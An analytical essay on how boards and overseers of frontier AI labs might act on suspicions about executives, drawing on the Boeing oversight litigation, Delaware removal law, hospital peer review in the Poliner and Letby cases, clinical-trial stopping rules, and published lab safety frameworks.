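After the Lion Air crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the directors that the 737 MAX was safe. In mid-November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the plane's software from airlines and pilots, which Muilenburg denied. So the directors knew that a new model had crashed and that a newspaper had accused Boeing of concealing a hazard in its software. The board held its first call about the crash on 23 November, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors discussed an investigation of their own but decided to wait for the regulators to finish.

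The directors could have asked why the software relied on one sensor, whether the planes should keep flying while engineers worked on a fix, and how likely another crash was. By December 2018, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The directors would have had to ask for that figure, and they might not have obtained it even then. The first crash was easily enough to justify an independent inquiry, although one crash doesn't prove that a plane is defective.

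After the second crash, the board knew that two new planes had gone down in similar ways within five months. Regulators in much of the world grounded the 737 MAX within days, and the FAA did so on 13 March. The board set up a temporary committee in April to review how Boeing designed its planes, and a permanent safety committee in August. It removed Muilenburg as chairman in October and forced him out as chief executive in December. These steps and their order were sensible, but the board could have set up the temporary committee in November 2018.

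Zurn ruled that the stockholders had an arguable case under both parts of the *Stone* test, because the board had no real system for monitoring safety and had treated the first crash as a legal and public relations problem rather than as a red flag. One director, David Calhoun, had described a prompt response in interviews, but the records did not support his account. Zurn inferred that directors who exaggerated what they had done presumably knew they should have done it. The directors protested in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification* that she had seen only a partial record, and said they were confident about the full one.

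The parties settled two months after the ruling. Zurn (2026) lists the terms in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a later case against the same company. Boeing received $237.5 million. It also committed to having a safety committee of independent directors that would receive extensive reports, separate people as chair and chief executive, and at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety. The money went to Boeing because stockholders in such a suit claim for the company's losses, so the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

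In *Max Oversight Duties*, Shapira (2022) saw the start of a stricter era, in which judges examine safety oversight more closely and give stockholders the internal documents they need to bring a case. In 2025, Delaware limited that access mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. A board that wants to show it took a warning seriously should therefore record in its minutes what it asked.

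### Officers' warnings and yellow flags

Boards depend on executives to pass warnings on. In January 2023 Laster ruled, in the case against McDonald's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, that executives owe a duty of oversight too. McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties* reports that the court saw this as a natural extension of earlier cases. An executive's duty may cover only their own area, according to Young Conaway's *Distressed Governance Tracker* (2023). At a lab, a head of safety who knew that staff were skipping required tests and deliberately kept it from the board could be liable to the company. That gives directors a legal reason to expect the news, and gives the head of safety an argument against a chief executive who wants to keep it quiet.

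Five weeks later Laster dismissed the oversight claims against McDonald's directors (Goodwin, 2023). The directors had known that harassment was a problem, but they had responded with new policies and training, and even a response that works badly does not count as ignoring the problem.

The 2026 Boeing case arose after a panel called a door plug flew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet on 5 January 2024, leaving a hole in the cabin. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and never put them back. Stockholders sued again, and this time Zurn dismissed the case.

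Boeing's new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the board had discussed safety at every meeting. The stockholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with reports that directors had received, and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn thought that treating the reports this way would punish the board for doing what *Caremark* requires. To count as a red flag, a report has to show that the company is breaking the law or heading for a disaster, so clearly that ignoring it implies conscious neglect. The disaster that follows also has to resemble the one in the warning, so a report about lost tools doesn't count as a warning about missing bolts.

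One of the reports shows how lenient this test is. Boeing workers sometimes stamped a manufacturing step as complete when it wasn't. Managers told the board about the problem in 2022 and described their remedies. In 2023 they reported that the rate of such stamping had stayed steady since 2021 and that the remedies had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn still saw this as a problem that managers were working on, so the board did not have to step in. She called such reports yellow flags.

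Many of the reports that reach a lab's safety committee would probably be yellow flags too. Suppose managers report every quarter that outsiders can still get around a model's safeguards and that a team is working on it. The directors could accept these reports for two years without much legal risk. But they would be doing a poor job, because repeated failure to fix a problem is evidence about the managers responsible for it. When a board first hears of such a problem, it can set a target and a deadline, and agree to limit the model's use if managers miss them.

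### Who may remove whom

The bylaws of a Delaware company usually let its board dismiss the chief executive at any time, with or without cause. Cause mostly affects severance, as it did when McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook. A dismissed chief executive can sue for money promised in the contract, but courts will seldom order the company to give the job back.

Removing someone from the board is harder. A chief executive who is also a director stays on the board after losing the job unless the stockholders vote to remove them or they agree to resign. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without cause. If the company staggers its directors' terms, so that only some face election each year, stockholders need cause unless the charter allows removal without it. If one class of shares elects a director, only holders of that class can vote to remove that director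 without cause. This rule helps protect the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust from removal by the company's other stockholders.

In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), a Delaware judge held that a director whom stockholders want to remove for cause must receive specific charges and a chance to answer them before the vote. The other directors can't remove a colleague themselves. They can ask the Court of Chancery to do it, but only if a court has already convicted the director of a related felony or found a breach of loyalty, and removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company.

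The law gives a chief executive much less protection from surprise. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development* (2014), directors of a software company secretly planned to dismiss its founder and chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, and did so at a regular board meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors don't have to announce their plans before such a meeting. A court could have cancelled the dismissal if they had tricked him, but Klaassen lost the right to challenge it on that ground by going along with it for months before suing.

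Acting in secret is riskier for directors when the founder has the votes to stop them. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), two directors of a small company called SpectruMedix secretly arranged to issue shares that would end the founder's control, then dismissed him. The judge reversed both the share issue and the dismissal, because the founder was also a director and could have replaced the other two if he had known their plan. Directors of a founder-controlled lab should get advice on this risk before they plan anything in private.

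A public benefit corporation has the same removal rules, but its directors can openly say they dismissed a profitable chief executive to protect the public. Directors of an ordinary company would need to connect the decision to stockholders' long-term interests, though judges rarely examine that connection closely.

When a nonprofit has no voting members, its directors usually choose their own successors, and the bylaws may let a majority of them remove a fellow director or the chief executive. No stockholder can reverse their decisions, although a state attorney general can sue if they betray the charity's purpose.

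None of these rules sets a level of certainty that a board must reach before it dismisses a chief executive. Directors have to inform themselves, act honestly and avoid deceit, but they can lawfully act on a 30% suspicion. They can also lawfully do very little until a warning is glaring, provided they have a working system for hearing about problems. The law therefore leaves the choice of threshold almost entirely to the board. Directors still have to decide whether they should act, even if a lawyer advises them that they have no duty to.

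### Whether these duties reach catastrophic AI risk

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Oversight claims rarely reach trial. An $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers did in July 2025, and Yehonatan Shiman describes it as perhaps the first such suit against a public company's directors to do so (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026). The parties settled on the second day, so the trial produced no ruling.

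Several writers expect the duty to cover AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) compares Blue Bell to a company that runs increasingly through AI agents and has no means of bringing their risks to the board. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that companies are adopting AI so fast that even well-governed ones may lack the minimum reporting system. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) applies the duty to self-improving systems and suggests that a logistics firm whose routing agent rewrites its own code might make a cleaner test case than a frontier lab.

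They are probably right that a board needs some system for hearing about AI risks that are central to its business, and it would be hard to argue that model safety isn't central to a frontier lab's. But such a system would only give the lab what Boeing already had by 2022, which was a committee and a steady supply of reports.

A deeper objection is that the duty protects the company from lawbreaking and loss, not the rest of the world. Delaware judges distinguish legal risk, where directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, from business risk, where they have wide discretion. They have treated the risk of crimes by outsiders as business risk. Hackers had used software made by SolarWinds to get into its customers' networks, and in 2022 a judge dismissed a claim against the company's directors because they had broken no law and had not acted in bad faith. If a stranger uses a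 lab's model to attack a hospital, the lab's directors could make a similar defence.

Loyal directors have to prevent a catastrophe that would ruin the company, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion could gain $15 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage and bankrupting the lab. Stockholders face an expected loss of $10 billion, which is less than the gain. Directors who thought only about the company would therefore release the model, even though the expected damage to everyone is $100 billion.

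*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, argues that the duty can also extend to risks that no binding law covers, if the company depends heavily on the thing at risk, the danger is widespread, and voluntary standards point to a duty to act. Catastrophic AI risk might meet those conditions. But the center relies on the SolarWinds case, which the directors won. The judge in that case could imagine liability for a business risk only in an extreme hypothetical, and the 2026 Boeing ruling repeats the distinction between legal and business risk. The center's reading is unlikely to prevail soon.

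New safety statutes offer a stronger reply, because they turn some business risks into legal ones. California's SB 53, for example, makes it illegal for a large developer to breach its own safety framework. A lab might be willing to pay the maximum penalty of $1 million to release a model a month early, but its directors can't lawfully make that trade. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, whose mine exploded and killed 29 people, a Delaware judge held that directors can't be loyal to a company while knowingly having it break the law for profit. So once directors know that managers plan to skip a test the framework requires, they have to stop it, however small the fine. But because the lab writes the framework, this duty protects the public only as far as the lab's own rules do.

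Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom. In the example above, they could count the whole $100 billion and refuse the release, but few people could force them to. In a listed company such as Anthropic, stockholders need to hold about $2 million of its shares to sue over how the directors balanced profit against the public interest. By statute, disinterested directors who get that balance wrong have not acted in bad faith unless the charter says they have. A lab that wanted to hold its directors accountable for ignoring a danger to the public could state in its charter that getting the balance wrong counts as bad faith.

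## How hospitals restrict a doctor before the facts are settled

Company law lets a board decide how much evidence it wants before acting. Hospitals have had to be more specific about the evidence they require, because a dangerous doctor may hurt another patient while colleagues are still debating an earlier case. American hospitals can restrict doctors early, in small steps and on limited evidence, and a federal law protects the people who make those decisions from most claims for damages.

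### From routine monitoring to revocation

A state licenses a doctor to practise medicine, but each hospital decides what the doctor may do there by granting privileges, which are permissions for particular kinds of work. One privilege might cover cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. A hospital can withdraw that privilege and still let the cardiologist treat patients on the wards. Doctors on the hospital's staff judge each other's work, a process called peer review, and the hospital's board makes the final decision on privileges.

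The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, requires them to routinely track every doctor's performance, for example through complication rates. When the figures look unusual or a colleague reports a bad case, the hospital can start a focused review, in which specialists go through a set of the doctor's cases. It can also appoint a proctor, an experienced colleague who watches the doctor work or checks each case afterwards. Doctors new to a hospital automatically go through focused review and often have a proctor, so neither step is necessarily an accusation.

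If the concerns remain, the hospital can limit the doctor's procedures, perhaps by requiring a second opinion before each one or by withdrawing a single privilege. It can also impose a precautionary suspension, which removes privileges immediately, before any hearing, or revoke them permanently, normally after a hearing.

Routine monitoring would be the easiest of these steps for a lab's board to copy. If directors received the same test logs after every release, they could look into a skipped test without making a sudden request that would alert a dishonest executive.

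### What the 1986 Act protects

Congress had two main worries when it passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, according to the federal appeals judge Higginbotham (2008), in *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems*. Incompetent doctors were moving from state to state without anyone discovering their records, and the threat of lawsuits was putting doctors off reviewing their colleagues. The Act therefore protects reviewers from damages if they took their action:

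1. "in the reasonable belief" that it would help patients get good treatment;
2. having first made a reasonable attempt to find out what had happened;
3. after giving the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or other procedures that were fair in the circumstances;
4. in the reasonable belief that the facts they then knew warranted it.

The law presumes that reviewers met all four conditions. A doctor who sues has to show that the reviewers more likely than not failed to meet at least one.

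Reviewers can't always hold a hearing before restricting a doctor, so the Act has two exceptions. They can restrict or suspend a doctor for up to 14 days without a hearing while they investigate whether to do more. They can also suspend a doctor immediately, with no 14-day limit, if failing to do so "may result in an imminent danger to the health of any individual", but they must then provide notice and a hearing, or another adequate procedure. The word "may" makes this a low standard, because reviewers don't have to think the doctor will probably hurt someone.

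The Act gives hospitals less freedom to keep restrictions secret. The Social Security Administration's *P.L. 99–660* (1986) requires a hospital to tell the state medical board about any peer review decision that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days. The hospital must also report a doctor who gives up privileges during an investigation or in return for the hospital dropping it. The reports go into a national data bank that other hospitals must check before granting privileges, and a hospital that doesn't report can lose its protection from damages for three years.

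This rule stops a hospital from quietly passing a dangerous doctor on to another hospital. Labs have no equivalent, so an executive who resigns during a safety inquiry can start at a competitor the following week. But the 30-day threshold also gives hospitals a reason to keep restrictions short. At the Dallas hospital in the *Poliner* case, the rules allowed a temporary restriction of up to 29 days, made up of an initial 15 days and a 14-day extension.

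### Poliner's 29 days

On 12 May 1998 a patient having a heart attack arrived at Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas. Lawrence Poliner, a cardiologist with more than 20 years' experience, opened a partly blocked artery but missed a completely blocked one. A colleague saw the missed blockage on a monitor in the control room. The patient later bled internally and went into shock, and the specialist who stepped in testified that the patient could have died within an hour.

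James Knochel, who chaired the internal medicine department, already knew of four other cases. In one, an 88-year-old woman had died during a catheterisation, and reviewers wondered whether Poliner should have treated her with drugs instead. In another, Poliner had reused an entry site that nurses feared was contaminated. The hospital had reviewed and cleared one of the four. None would have proved much alone, but three had come to Knochel within a few months.

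Knochel asked Poliner to agree to an "abeyance", a temporary halt to his work in the catheterisation lab, and told him the alternative was suspension. Poliner received the abeyance letter on the afternoon of 14 May, with a deadline of 5 p.m. Knochel refused him time to consult a lawyer, and Poliner signed the letter.

Six cardiologists then reviewed 44 of his cases and judged the care substandard in more than half, so the hospital extended the restriction. Poliner met the department's advisory committee on 11 June, and the next day its members voted unanimously to suspend his catheterisation and echocardiography (heart ultrasound) privileges. In November a hearing committee decided that the evidence available in June had justified the suspension, but that he should have his privileges back provided another cardiologist checked his next 30 cases.

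Poliner sued. The trial judge ruled that the Act protected everyone involved in the June suspension and left the jury to decide only about the earlier restriction. The jurors therefore never heard what the six cardiologists had concluded. They awarded him more than $360 million, although he had shown about $10,000 in lost income. The judge cut the award to about $33 million, including interest.

In July 2008 the appeals court threw out the whole award. Higginbotham wrote that under the Act, the reviewers' belief had to be reasonable on the facts they had, but it didn't have to be correct. The protection would be of little use if a doctor could defeat it by finding experts who later disagreed with the reviewers. Knochel had admitted at trial that he lacked the evidence to call Poliner a "present danger", which was the test for suspension in the hospital's own rules. His admission didn't change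 the outcome, because a hospital can break its own rules and still meet the Act's standards.

The hospital's conduct was mostly reasonable. One serious error and several recent doubts justified stopping one kind of work for two weeks. The hospital left Poliner's other privileges alone at first and restricted him further only after it had learned more. The 5 p.m. deadline is harder to defend, because giving him until the next morning to find a lawyer would have put no patient at risk as long as he stayed out of the catheterisation lab.

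The review of 44 cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Finding fault with more than half of them means little if the reviewers would have faulted 40% of an average colleague's cases, but it is damning if they would have faulted only 5%. People who know they are examining a doctor in trouble tend to find fault. A lab's board that wants outsiders to judge an executive's past release decisions could mix in decisions by other people and remove the names.

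### Reviews that punish rivals and critics

Poliner, who practised alone, blamed the larger cardiology groups at the hospital, which he said wanted to be rid of a competitor. The appeals court doubted that he had proved this, but doctors do sometimes use peer review against competitors. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the US Supreme Court restored a jury's verdict for Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon. He had turned down a partnership at the town's main clinic and set up a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then took a leading part in a peer review that threatened his privileges at the only hospital in town.

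Critics complain that the 1986 Act lets doctors like Patrick recover little by suing. Law Journal Newsletters (2008) says it "squelched many hopes for financial compensation for peer-review excesses". The Act's test for protecting reviewers is objective, so even a reviewer who hates the doctor is protected if a fair-minded reviewer could have taken the same action on the same facts.

People's motives matter because they affect which files they open. Any busy doctor makes mistakes, and a rival who searches only one colleague's files may well find enough mistakes to make a restriction look reasonable. There is still a decent argument for ignoring motives, because a missed artery is just as dangerous when a rival reports it, and nearly every accused doctor can find someone on the panel with a grudge or a competing practice.

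The Act has some safeguards against this. It doesn't protect decisions based mainly on a doctor's fees, advertising or other ways of seeking business. It also describes a hearing procedure that automatically satisfies the third condition. Under that procedure, nobody on the panel may be in direct economic competition with the doctor, and the doctor can bring a lawyer and question witnesses. Doctors can still ask a court to order a hospital to stop an abusive review, even if they can't win damages. According to a court opinion in UNLV's *Chapter 4.D.1*, the protection covers antitrust claims but not suits under federal civil rights law.

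These rules do more to restrain the people who judge a case than the people who start a review. Routine monitoring probably protects better against a selective search, because it collects the same figures on everyone. Labs need both kinds of protection. A director with money in a competing lab shouldn't help judge a chief executive, and whoever brings the complaint shouldn't choose which decisions the investigators examine.

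Leaders can also use a formal process against their critics. At an English hospital, senior doctors who voiced a suspicion ended up apologising for it in writing.

### The Countess of Chester Hospital

Deaths on the neonatal unit at the Countess of Chester Hospital rose in 2015 and 2016. Consultants, the unit's senior doctors, noticed that one nurse, Lucy Letby, was repeatedly on duty when babies died or collapsed unexpectedly. Juries later convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. She says she is innocent, and the convictions are under official review. How well the hospital handled the consultants' suspicion depends on what its executives knew at the time, not on whether she is guilty.

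The unit's lead consultant, Stephen Brearey, first noticed the pattern in the summer of 2015. Early the next year he reviewed the deaths with a specialist from another hospital and asked to meet the executives, but they didn't meet until May. In late June two triplets, known as Babies O and P, died on consecutive days. Brearey has testified that he telephoned the duty executive that evening to ask her to keep Letby off the unit, and that she refused because there was no evidence. Letby worked the next day, and another baby collapsed. (Jurors couldn't reach a verdict on that collapse.)

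In July 2016 the hospital moved Letby to office duties. The consultants wanted the police to investigate, but the executives commissioned reviews instead. The executives' lawyers later told the public inquiry that their clients had expected "a complex and multifactorial explanation" and believed they had to obtain evidence of wrongdoing before going to the police. According to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript of Legal representatives of Core Participants Opening Statements* (2024), the executives saw nothing tangible in the allegation beyond Letby's presence and struggled to know what they could say to justify a criminal investigation.

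Requiring a hospital to find proof before the police can investigate is close to circular, because the police have powers to search homes, seize records and question suspects, and a hospital has none of them. Under that requirement, a careful killer will never face an investigation.

The reviews couldn't provide the proof either. A team from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health visited in September 2016 to examine how the unit worked, not to investigate each death. Private Eye, whose column doubts the case against Letby, reports that the consultants told the team about the shift pattern and a "gut feeling", and that Letby's colleagues thought highly of her. Jane Hawdon, a neonatologist, then reviewed the records of 17 cases and found significant suboptimal care in 14. She also suggested a forensic review of four deaths that she could not explain.

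Meanwhile, Letby filed a grievance about her removal. The November 2016 report on it, as Private Eye quotes it, recommended letting her return to the unit, partly because the external reviews had raised no suspicion of her. But reviewers who aren't looking for deliberate harm will usually report no sign of it even if it happened, so their lack of suspicion was almost no evidence either way. In early 2017 the consultants sent Letby their apology. The hospital went to the police that spring, about ten months after it had moved her, and Cheshire Police opened an investigation in May.

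### The inquiry and the challenge to the convictions

The Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the judge Kathryn Thirlwall, published its report on 15 September 2026. She concluded that nobody had protected the babies from the nurse Lucy Letby, although doctors had repeatedly raised concerns, according to *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Inquiry* (2026) reports that the inquiry found several missed chances to act, including warnings before Babies O and P died.

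Thirlwall answered the executives' demand for evidence with "Suspicion is enough", and the health secretary repeated those words to Parliament in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026). She also thought the Royal College should have known at once that this was a matter for the police, and she criticised the hospital for "an exercise in spin" to avoid calling the police. The government has apologised to the families and promised a full response to her 17 recommendations.

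One recommendation is a one-page protocol for managers who hear that a member of staff may have deliberately harmed a patient. The version in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* requires managers to act immediately on any suspicion raised in good faith, even if they don't believe it or the person raising it is unsure. They may do nothing only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record why they think so. An early step is to move the suspected person away from patients.

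Courts twice refused Letby permission to appeal in 2024. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal, is now reviewing her convictions. In July 2026 it directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email by a key prosecution witness that differs from his trial evidence. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that in November her lawyers asked for an urgent review, citing reported concerns about the clinical work of Peter Hindmarsh, a prosecution expert, and alleged disclosure failures.

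Some people think the inquiry should have waited. The former executives asked Thirlwall to pause it while the challenge went ahead, but she refused (*Lucy Letby public inquiry will not be paused*, Inverness Courier). A critic in Parliament objected that the inquiry assumed Letby's guilt in every question it asked (Westminster Brief).

That criticism somewhat weakens the finding that earlier action would have saved babies' lives, since moving a nurse would have saved none of them if nobody was harming them. It does much less to weaken the finding that the executives should have acted on the consultants' warnings. If Letby is innocent, an early police investigation might have cleared her within months and directed attention to poor care while there was still time to improve it.

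In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Written Closing Submission of Family Group 2 and 3* (2025), the families' lawyers similarly called the insulin poisoning of one baby, Child F, a clear opportunity to detect the crimes. Hindmarsh, an expert witness, explained the insulin evidence to the jury, so this part of the case may look different after the review. But a blood result suggesting that someone had given a baby insulin needed an urgent explanation in 2015, whether the cause was a crime, a mix-up or a faulty test.

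### How sure the executives needed to be

The executives were right that a shift pattern is weak evidence of murder. Across many hospitals, some units will have a bad year by chance, and on such a unit some nurse will have been present for more of the deaths than the others. The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk was sentenced to life in prison partly because of statistics about her shifts, and a court acquitted her in 2010 after experts discredited those statistics.

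Their mistake was to demand near-proof of a crime before taking steps that needed only a reasonable doubt about safety. Suppose the suspicion had just a 1% chance of being true. Suppose also that wrongly moving a nurse to paid office work for a month would do 1 unit of harm, and that further killings would do 1,000 units, of which the move would prevent 90%. By the formula for weighing the two mistakes, the move is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 900), or about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the threshold would have to be about nine times higher to change the answer. The threshold for calling the police would be somewhat higher, because an investigation frightens families and staff, but still far below the standard for a conviction.

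Moving someone out of clinical work harms them more the longer it lasts. Letby spent two years in an office before the police arrested her in July 2018. An innocent nurse would have lost much of her career by then, before anyone had established whether she had done anything wrong. Moving her on little evidence was acceptable only if an investigation that could clear her started quickly, which the American 14-day provision encourages.

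The hospital also made the effect of the move hard to judge, because in the same month it stopped taking the most premature babies, who are the most likely to die. Deaths on the unit then fell, but they would have fallen whether the cause had been a nurse or a unit unable to care for such vulnerable babies. A lab that suspends an executive and tightens its testing rules in the same week will find it just as hard to tell what had been wrong. It may still be right to do both, but directors shouldn't then treat fewer incidents as proof that the executive was to blame.

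*The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Chris Ham, 2026) argues that the inquiry concentrated on the executives and neglected the hospital's board. The board's part-time directors were the overseers, and they depended on those same executives for information. The inquiry does recommend that boards monitor all deaths of babies and children, and that every hospital decide in advance how worrying patterns will be reported to senior management. A lab's safety committee could adopt a similar rule for serious model incidents, with the reports going to directors as well.

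### Where a chief executive is unlike a doctor

A lab's chief executive, like a surgeon, has powers that can injure people who never agreed to the risk, and the danger continues during an investigation. In both cases, overseers can take away one dangerous power without deciding whether the person did anything wrong. The comparison is weaker for proving the charge.

Hospitals have base rates, which show how often things go wrong for an ordinary doctor. Suppose a cardiologist does 200 procedures a year and 2% of such procedures normally lead to a serious complication, so four complications would be typical. An average doctor has only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of having 12 or more through bad luck, so 12 would be a good reason for a focused review. It would not be proof, because if a hospital monitors 300 average doctors with this caseload, there is about a one in five chance that at least one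 will reach 12 by luck alone.

A chief executive might approve five major releases in a year. If an ordinary careful executive had a 2% chance of a serious incident with each release, the chance of at least one that year would be about 10%, so a single incident is weak evidence of carelessness. Nobody knows the real figure for a careful executive. Overseers will never have enough outcomes to judge by, so they have to look at how the executive made each decision.

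Judging those decisions is harder than judging a cardiologist's. Six colleagues could look at Poliner's films and largely agree on what a competent doctor would have seen. Specialists in AI safety disagree about which tests a model needs and how much a worrying result matters, and most of the people with direct experience work for the lab or a competitor. Overseers can partly avoid this problem by asking narrower questions, such as whether the lab ran the tests it had promised and reported the results accurately. An outside evaluator can answer those questions with some confidence even if specialists disagree about whether the model is safe.

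Hospitals can also replace people easily. Another cardiologist could do Poliner's procedures the next morning, and another nurse could cover Letby's shifts. Replacing a lab's chief executive may take months and cause resignations. A mistaken suspension would therefore do more harm at a lab, which is a reason to require more evidence than a hospital would. But this difference mostly disappears if overseers take away only the power to approve releases, because someone else can read the test results and sign, or the release can wait.

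For the same reason, Thirlwall's rule would be too sweeping for a lab if it applied to the executive's whole job. Few nurses are ever sincerely suspected of murder, but sincere complaints about the leadership are probably common at a large lab. If every complaint suspended the chief executive for a few weeks, nobody could run the company. But a sincere and specific report could reasonably delay one release by a few days while someone independent checks it.

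Hospitals and AI labs differ most in who controls the information. Presbyterian's reviewers had Poliner's films and charts, and several colleagues had seen the patient themselves. Poliner couldn't decide what the reviewers read, and he had no power over their jobs. A lab's overseers depend on its executives for information, much as the board in Chester did. They should therefore be slower than a hospital to trust a clean review, and quicker to impose a short restriction when someone withholds records.

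Labs could copy the abeyance almost unchanged. Presbyterian had written it into its rules before anyone complained about Poliner, so nobody had to invent a procedure during the dispute. A similar clause in a lab's executive contracts could let the overseers transfer power over releases to a named deputy for up to 14 days during an investigation. The executive would keep their title, salary and all other duties, and would have a day to consult a lawyer while the deputy was already in charge. The power would return automatically on the fifteenth day unless the overseers had found something new and voted to continue.

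## Thresholds agreed in advance

Clinical trials go further than Presbyterian's abeyance rule, because the people who can stop a trial usually agree beforehand how strong the evidence must be at each review. A lab's overseers could also agree in advance how strong the evidence about its executives or models must be before they step in.

### Why early looks need a higher bar

A large clinical trial normally has a data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the trial's sponsor. They see the results as they accumulate, while the sponsor and the treating doctors usually don't. If the new drug looks clearly better or worse than the alternative, the board can recommend stopping the trial.

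Testing the data repeatedly during a trial makes a false alarm more likely. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A board that tests a useless drug once therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, because random variation could produce a significant result at any of the five tests. The figure is lower than the 23% expected from five unrelated tests because each test includes all the earlier patients.

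Statisticians correct for this by making the early looks stricter. The Haybittle-Peto rule requires, at every look except the last, a result that chance would produce less than 0.1% of the time. The O'Brien-Fleming rule starts far stricter and relaxes as data accumulate.

| Look | No correction | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
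| 3 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Chance of any false alarm | 14% | Just over 5% | 5% |

A safety committee that reviews complaints about the leadership every quarter is also taking repeated looks. If a good chief executive has a 5% chance of looking alarming in any one quarter, and the quarters are independent, the chance of looking alarming at least once in eight quarters is 34%. The committee needs to correct for this if it reacts to the worst quarter, but not if it keeps one running probability and lets the quiet quarters lower it.

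### Stopping for harm

Trial boards often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Evidence for stopping early for benefit has to be strong enough to persuade doctors to change what they prescribe, and early results tend to exaggerate how well a drug works. To stop for harm, the board only has to decide that it shouldn't expose more volunteers to the drug. But the evidence of harm can't be trivial, because hardly anyone will test a drug again after a board has stopped a trial for that reason.

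The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Such heartbeats predict sudden death, so many doctors were already prescribing the drugs. In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of them, encainide and flecainide, on their monitoring board's advice. After an average of ten months in the trial, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo.

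The gap in death rates was 4.64 percentage points. Chance typically shifts a gap like this by about 1.18 points (its standard error), so the observed gap was 3.9 standard errors. That exceeded the roughly 3.3 that the Haybittle-Peto rule requires to stop a trial at an early look, but not the 4.6 that the O'Brien-Fleming rule requires at the first of five looks. A board that applied the O'Brien-Fleming rule equally to harm and benefit would have had to continue the trial, even though 34 more patients had died on the drugs than in the comparison group.

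### What crossing a threshold obliges a lab to do

Frontier labs also set thresholds in advance, but for what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches "High" in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

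Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections for models that could help people with basic training make known biological weapons. For AI that could replace its entire research staff, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but it won't promise to meet that standard alone. It commits to delaying such models mainly when it has a clear lead, or when all its serious competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them.

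Google DeepMind has two tiers of thresholds. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, explains that the lower tier triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, before broad deployment an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

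At each lab, insiders normally judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without them, though the board can reverse those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. A clinical trial sponsor with this arrangement would appoint its own monitoring board and could disregard its advice.

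The labs can also relax or rewrite the rules. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It has to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI's leadership decides on amendments to the framework through the ordinary process. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

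Anthropic has one rule that automatically passes a decision to its overseers. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a say over particular models, which their share doesn't give them. But the rule is part of a voluntary policy that the board could change after consulting the trustees, without needing their approval.

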